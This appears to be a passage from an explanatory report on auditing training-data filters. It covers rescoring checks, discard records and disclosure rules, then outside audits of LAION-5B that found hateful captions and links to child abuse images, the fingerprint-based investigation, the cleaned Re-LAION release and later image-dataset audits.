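The tolerance is necessary because computers round their results as they go, so the order of additions can change the total. If a machine kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 would give 100 when added from left to right, but 101 if it added the two small numbers first. Different chips and software versions may add in different orders.

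The right tolerance varies between classifiers, so the developer has to measure it. The developer can score 10,000 documents on both types of machine with a trusted copy of the model, then set the tolerance just above the largest difference. If that difference is 0.002, the tolerance could be 0.003. A tamperer could still change decisions on pages within 0.003 of the threshold, so the second team should also check whether the changed decisions mostly go in one direction or concern one subject.

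Rescoring can cover far more documents than human reading. Suppose someone altered 10,000 stored scores in a pool of 15 billion pages. A random sample of 4.5 million pages would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered score. At 1,000 tokens per page and the speed at which Penedo's team scored FineWeb, rescoring the sample would take about two hours of GPU time. Fetching the pages again would add to the work.

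A large language model's labels may vary between runs, so the second team should generate each label several times and check whether the stored label is within the usual range. If another company hosts the annotator, the developer should also keep the annotator's original answers, in case the company withdraws the model.

If the scores match, the recorded model almost certainly produced them. The model could still have been tampered with, because a tampered classifier gives the same wrong scores on any machine. Detecting this requires comparing the model with a trusted or retrained copy.

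### Keeping track of discards

Rescoring and counting survivors by subject both depend on knowing what the filter removed. *FLUX* lists the removals at every step for 10,000 archive files:

| Step | Documents removed | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Language filter | 156.4 million | 344.0 billion |
| Repetition rules | 14.9 million | 19.4 billion |
| Standard quality rules | 12.6 million | 5.8 billion |
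| Extra quality rules | 6.8 million | 3.8 billion |
| Limit on deleted words | 6.5 million | 3.0 billion |
| Line cleaning | 1,163 | 1.4 billion |
| All other steps | 0.2 million | 0.5 billion |

(The pipeline moves text that fails the language filter to a separate multilingual collection instead of deleting it.)

Publishing these counts lets outsiders check the arithmetic. The files held 424.9 billion tokens, so subtracting the removals should leave 47.0 billion, but the paper reports 37.6 billion. Part of the gap may come from a mistake in the counts for web address filtering and clean-up, which add up to about 0.1 billion tokens, while the percentages printed beside them imply about 6.2 billion. If the percentages are right, this mistake explains about two thirds of the gap. A record for each document would show what caused the gap and which pages each step removed.

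*Salamandra Technical Report* (Gonzalez-Agirre, Pàmies and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of models for 35 European languages, states that the team removed documents with a quality score below 0.8 and didn't keep the original raw data. The filtering software is public, so outsiders can study the rules, and they could fetch some of the original pages from Common Crawl. But the team collected other text with its own crawlers, and those websites may have changed since.

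Storage cost is one reason to delete discarded text. The *FLUX* team's text takes up about 4.8 bytes per token, so DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 petabytes of storage. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, that is about $23,000 a month. A large company could easily pay this, but a university group might not be able to.

Privacy is a better reason not to keep discarded pages. If a filter removes pages that contain personal information, its discards concentrate that information in one place, and keeping them creates a new risk. Some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, is illegal to possess in most countries, so developers can't keep it for later audits.

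A developer can instead keep only each page's checksum and its position in the archive. Anyone with access to the archive can then fetch the page and use the checksum to confirm that the text is the same, but the checksum can't restore a page the archive no longer has. Checksums also don't fully protect privacy, because someone could work out a short text, such as a phone number, by calculating the checksum of every possible number.

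Another compromise is to keep the full text of a random sample of discards, leaving out anything illegal or private. A sample of one in every 10,000 of Olmo 3's discards would contain about 24 million documents. If the pipeline had wrongly removed a million bicycle repair guides, about 100 of them would be in the sample. But the sample would have only a 2% chance of containing any of the 198 discards in the earlier example of a rare subject, so the developer would still need a short record of every document.

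Hartmann and colleagues published an archive of this kind before Perspective's closure. It covers 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets and contains identifiers, scores and details of each query. It omits the texts, in keeping with the access limits on the original datasets. Users therefore have to get the texts from those datasets, and some may no longer be available.

### What disclosure rules require

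EU law requires much less detail than this. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the template that the European Commission published in July 2025, they must list their main data sources and describe in general terms how they removed illegal content. They don't have to give the version of any classifier, its threshold or the number of documents it removed, so a company could complete the summary accurately without having kept any scores.

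The Salamandra team followed a voluntary format called a datasheet, which includes questions about whether the developer saved the raw data and whether the filtering software is available. A developer can answer these questions without having kept a record of scores. Outsiders who want to know what a filter let through usually have to examine the dataset itself, which they can do only if the developer publishes it or an index to it.

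## What did outside audits of LAION-5B find that its filters missed?

In March 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, an index of 5.85 billion web images with their captions. Developers trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on parts of it. Outside researchers later found that it contained millions of probably hateful captions and over a thousand links to images of child sexual abuse.

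### How LAION filtered the images

In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) started with about 50 billion images from Common Crawl. As captions, they used alt text, the descriptions that screen readers read aloud. They used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each caption fitted its image, and dropped English pairs scoring below 0.28 and other pairs scoring below 0.26. This removed about 90% of the images.

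The safety checks also relied on CLIP. One filter deleted images that CLIP associated with illegal content. A second classifier scored each image from 0 to 1 for sexual content and flagged about 3% of the dataset, or 175 million images. A third, Q16, screened for other disturbing material, such as violence. The team tagged the images flagged by the other two classifiers but kept them in the dataset, so that researchers could study them and users could decide what to exclude.

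Schuhmann and colleagues warned that automatic filters were "far from perfect" and that harmful images would probably get through. They recommended the dataset only for academic research. In an appendix, they were more confident, stating that the tags caught almost all unsafe results.

An early version of the sexual content classifier caught 96.45% of the sexual images in a hand-checked test set and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the others. If the final version also missed 3.55% of sexual images, it would have left up to about 6.5 million of them untagged. The test covered sexual images in general, not illegal ones specifically.

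### Hateful captions

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, audited the captions of two datasets. One was LAION-400M, an earlier collection of 400 million pairs, and the other was LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They drew 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets. A public classifier called pysentimiento then estimated the probability that each caption was hateful, aggressive or targeted at particular people. Their measure was:

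hate content rate = 100 × captions with any of the three scores above the threshold ÷ captions sampled

| Dataset | Captions sampled | Hate content rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 3.2 million | 0.298% | 0.292–0.304% |
| LAION-2B-en | 12.8 million | 0.344% | 0.341–0.347% |

The rate was about 15% higher in the larger dataset. The paper reports a more cautious 12%, based on the gap between the nearest ends of the two intervals. Across the full datasets, these rates imply about 1.2 million flagged captions in LAION-400M and 8 million in LAION-2B-en.

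Birhane and colleagues concluded that scaling up had made the data worse, but they acknowledge that the increase might be explained by LAION lowering its CLIP cut-off from 0.30 to 0.28 between the two datasets. The index includes each pair's CLIP score, so anyone with a copy could test this by recounting only the pairs in LAION-2B-en that score above 0.30.

The confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes by the classifier, pysentimiento. If pysentimiento wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 500, mistakes would make up about 58% of the flagged captions in LAION-2B-en. A headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants scored 0.90 for hatefulness, though readers could reasonably disagree about whether it is hate speech or a political attack. The comparison between datasets is more reliable than either rate, because the same classifier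 scored both and the larger dataset had the higher rate at every threshold.

The audit also found hateful captions that an image filter can't catch. After the team excluded every image that LAION's classifier scored at 0.5 or more for sexual content, about 0.24% of the remaining captions still counted as hateful, roughly 70% of the original rate. Some captions described sexual violence against women but accompanied inoffensive pictures, so only a filter that checks the text could have found them.

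*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also compared models trained on the two datasets. The model trained on the larger dataset was five times as likely to match photographs of Black men with the label "criminal", and twice as likely to do so with photographs of Black women.

### Links to child abuse images

People had suspected for years that the LAION datasets included illegal images. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), a LAION engineer wrote in 2021 that there was no guarantee the filters had caught everything. In August 2022, someone reported a caption that seemed to refer to child abuse, and a LAION engineer replied seven months later. A senior researcher at Hugging Face, which hosted the index, said people had spent a lot of time looking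 for such images and found none.

Most people couldn't legally check LAION-5B for child abuse images. In the United States, viewing or searching for such images is a crime, and most research institutions have no exemption.

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, found a way to check without looking. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used fingerprints of images that child-protection organisations had already identified. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) The method had four main steps:

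1. Select the links most likely to lead to illegal images, using LAION's own scores among other clues.
2. Submit them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images and can recognise slightly altered copies.
3. Send any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff can legally view them.
4. Use the confirmed matches to improve the search, and compare the dataset's exact fingerprints with a list from a US child-protection body.

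Hendrix (2023) interviewed Thiel about the work in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. PhotoDNA accepted only five images per second by default, so checking all of LAION-5B would have taken 37 years.

The investigation found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The confirmed images make up about one in every 5.8 million entries. A random sample would have needed about 17 million entries to have a 95% chance of including one, so the investigation had to pick out suspicious links first.

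The count of 1,008 confirmed abuse images was certainly too low. Fingerprint lists are incomplete, and relying on LAION's scores may have caused the search to miss some illegal images. About 30% of the links that Thiel checked no longer worked. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate, there would have been about 1,440 when all the links were live. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number might be two to five times what the search found.

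LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. LAION (2023) said in a statement that day that it had used "rigorous filters" and had no tolerance for illegal content. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from journalists only a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks. Earlier notice would have let LAION act sooner, but LAION had itself been slow to act on an earlier warning. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers had reported the links to child-protection organisations.

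### Why LAION's checks failed

LAION's filter for illegal content used CLIP to compare each image with keywords. Thiel explained that people who post abuse images don't label them "underage", and that CLIP had never properly learned this legal concept.

The classifier for sexual content did better, giving very high scores to most of the abuse images that investigators later identified. But LAION had tagged high-scoring images rather than deleting them, and the tag didn't separate illegal images from legal pornography. Even if all 2,236 links that LAION eventually removed as suspected abuse material were among the 175 million tagged images, they would make up only one in 78,000.

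Most of the checks in earlier sections wouldn't have helped. A few thousand illegal images among billions wouldn't change a benchmark score. Looking through samples, training on the rejected images and planting known examples would all have required people to handle illegal material.

Matching fingerprints avoids this problem because a developer can compare lists of numbers without opening an image. Thiel believes that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while building the dataset if it had worked with a child-protection organisation. LAION would have needed a full copy of the fingerprint list, because a service limited to five images per second would have been too slow for a dataset of that size. Matching would still have missed images that no organisation had identified yet.

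Someone still has to view images to create the lists. Canadian law makes exceptions for research, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has an agreement with prosecutors. 404 Media also describes two researchers at Purdue University who have law enforcement status and do this work in a secure police facility.

### The cleaned version

LAION first hoped to restore the dataset in January 2024, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators*. The review took until August 30, when LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B. It had removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 Stanford confirmed. It found them using exact image fingerprints that it had calculated in early 2023 to guard against swapped images.

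| Source of fingerprints | Image fingerprints supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to more than 2,236 because some images were on more than one list. LAION called 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to suspected abuse images and said many of the links were probably dead. But the bound covers only images on these lists, and the exact fingerprints were checksums, which would not match resized copies.

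The overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many images they missed. The Canadian list included about 36% of the images matched by Stanford's. If it included the same share of all abuse images in LAION-5B, the dataset would have contained about 3,100 of them. The true number could be higher, because the two organisations had worked together, so their lists probably overlapped more than independent ones would.

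Publishing a cleaned version created another risk, because anyone who compared it with an old copy could have used the missing links as a guide to illegal images. LAION therefore removed those links along with about 65 million others that had very high sexual content scores and suspicious captions. For a stricter version, it removed 176 million. Users must now give their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading either version.

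LAION concluded that current filters alone can't reliably keep child abuse images out of web-scale datasets and recommended that other developers use fingerprint lists too.

### What unsafe images do to a model

Stanford's report said that the abuse images had probably influenced models trained on them, but that a model could also produce such material by combining what it learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. Repeated copies of one image are a particular concern because they could make a model more likely to reproduce a real victim's likeness.

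Nobody can legally test this directly. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) instead studied unsafe but legal images, including nudity, violence and weapons. They trained the same image generator on about 8 million images and varied only the unsafe share. The table shows how often a safety classifier flagged the generated images as unsafe.

| Unsafe share of training images | Ordinary prompts | Prompts designed to elicit unsafe images |
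|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

The unsafe training images made no measurable difference with ordinary prompts. Image quality scores hardly changed either, so a developer who tested only image quality and ordinary prompts would not have noticed that the filter had failed.

Filtering the training data reduced unsafe output but didn't eliminate it. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only training images that four separate classifiers all considered safe, 13.6% of the images generated in the full test were still unsafe. Most of the test prompts were designed to elicit unsafe images. The researchers suspect that the model can combine harmless images into harmful ones.

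In these experiments, the share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. If this also holds for illegal images, a few thousand links among billions would have had little effect on a model's overall behaviour, and the millions of pornographic images that LAION left in would have had a much larger one. Removing the illegal links would still be necessary for legal reasons and for the sake of the victims.

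### Later audits of image datasets

Audits since then have found similar failures. DataComp's CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B, contains 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. Its developers supplied the locations of detected faces, and the download software blurs those faces unless the user turns blurring off. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, estimate that the face detector missed real human faces in at least 100 million images. They also found credit card and passport numbers, and estimate that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés.

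The developers' own test had already suggested a problem of this size. The tool they chose found 90.5% of faces. At that rate, it would miss about 100 million faces in a collection with about 1.1 billion. A commercial tool they also tested found 93.75%, so it would still have missed nearly 70 million.

Another clue for the developers was that models trained on the blurred images could still guess people's race and gender far better than chance. The developers suggested that the tool might have missed some faces, and Hong and colleagues estimated how many.

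Smaller datasets contain toxic images too. *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (2025) describes an audit of 558,000 captioned images used to train LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. After finding toxic images by hand, the auditors used one classifier for the images and another for the captions, as Birhane and colleagues had recommended.

Some developers now build on earlier audits. *MONET* (2026) describes an image dataset whose developers used the stricter Re-LAION list to remove 1.29 million images. They then removed another 1.19 million that at least one of three classifiers had flagged, leaving 118.6 million. Finally, they inspected the 100 images most similar to a few known sexual ones and found nothing harmful. Such a small check can't rule out rare harmful images or kinds of harm that the examples didn't represent.

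### The case for and against a public index

LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them and report problems. Its history partly supports this. An outside audit of LAION-400M led the team to improve its tagging for LAION-5B, and Thiel says that Stanford could investigate LAION-5B only because it was public. Closed datasets built from the same web pages may contain the same images. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford scanned only LAION's data, so the investigation is no evidence that closed datasets are cleaner.

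The critics' main concern is that publishing an index of images also helps distribute them. LAION-5B held only links, but anyone who used it to download the images would also have downloaded the illegal ones. The index was available for about 21 months, and LAION can't recall the copies that others made. Thiel at first hoped to clean the dataset, but he later told 404 Media that websites should stop hosting it and that some copies might be kept for research.

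Openness can also leave the work of finding mistakes to the people harmed by them. LAION's search tool let people look for their own pictures and ask for their removal. Hong and colleagues point out that others could use the same tool to collect personal information. When one person found their medical records in LAION-5B, a member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

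The critics are right about unrestricted downloads, but outsiders do need to be able to inspect the data, as LAION argues. Developers could meet both concerns by giving approved auditors access without publishing the links. A company with a closed dataset could also calculate its images' fingerprints and let a child-protection organisation check them against the fingerprints of known abuse images. Auditors would still need the captions and pictures to find hateful text or exposed résumés.

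Such access may be getting harder to get. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of the model LAION used to select attractive images, notes that developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data. This makes it hard to tell how many current image generators still depend on LAION's datasets.
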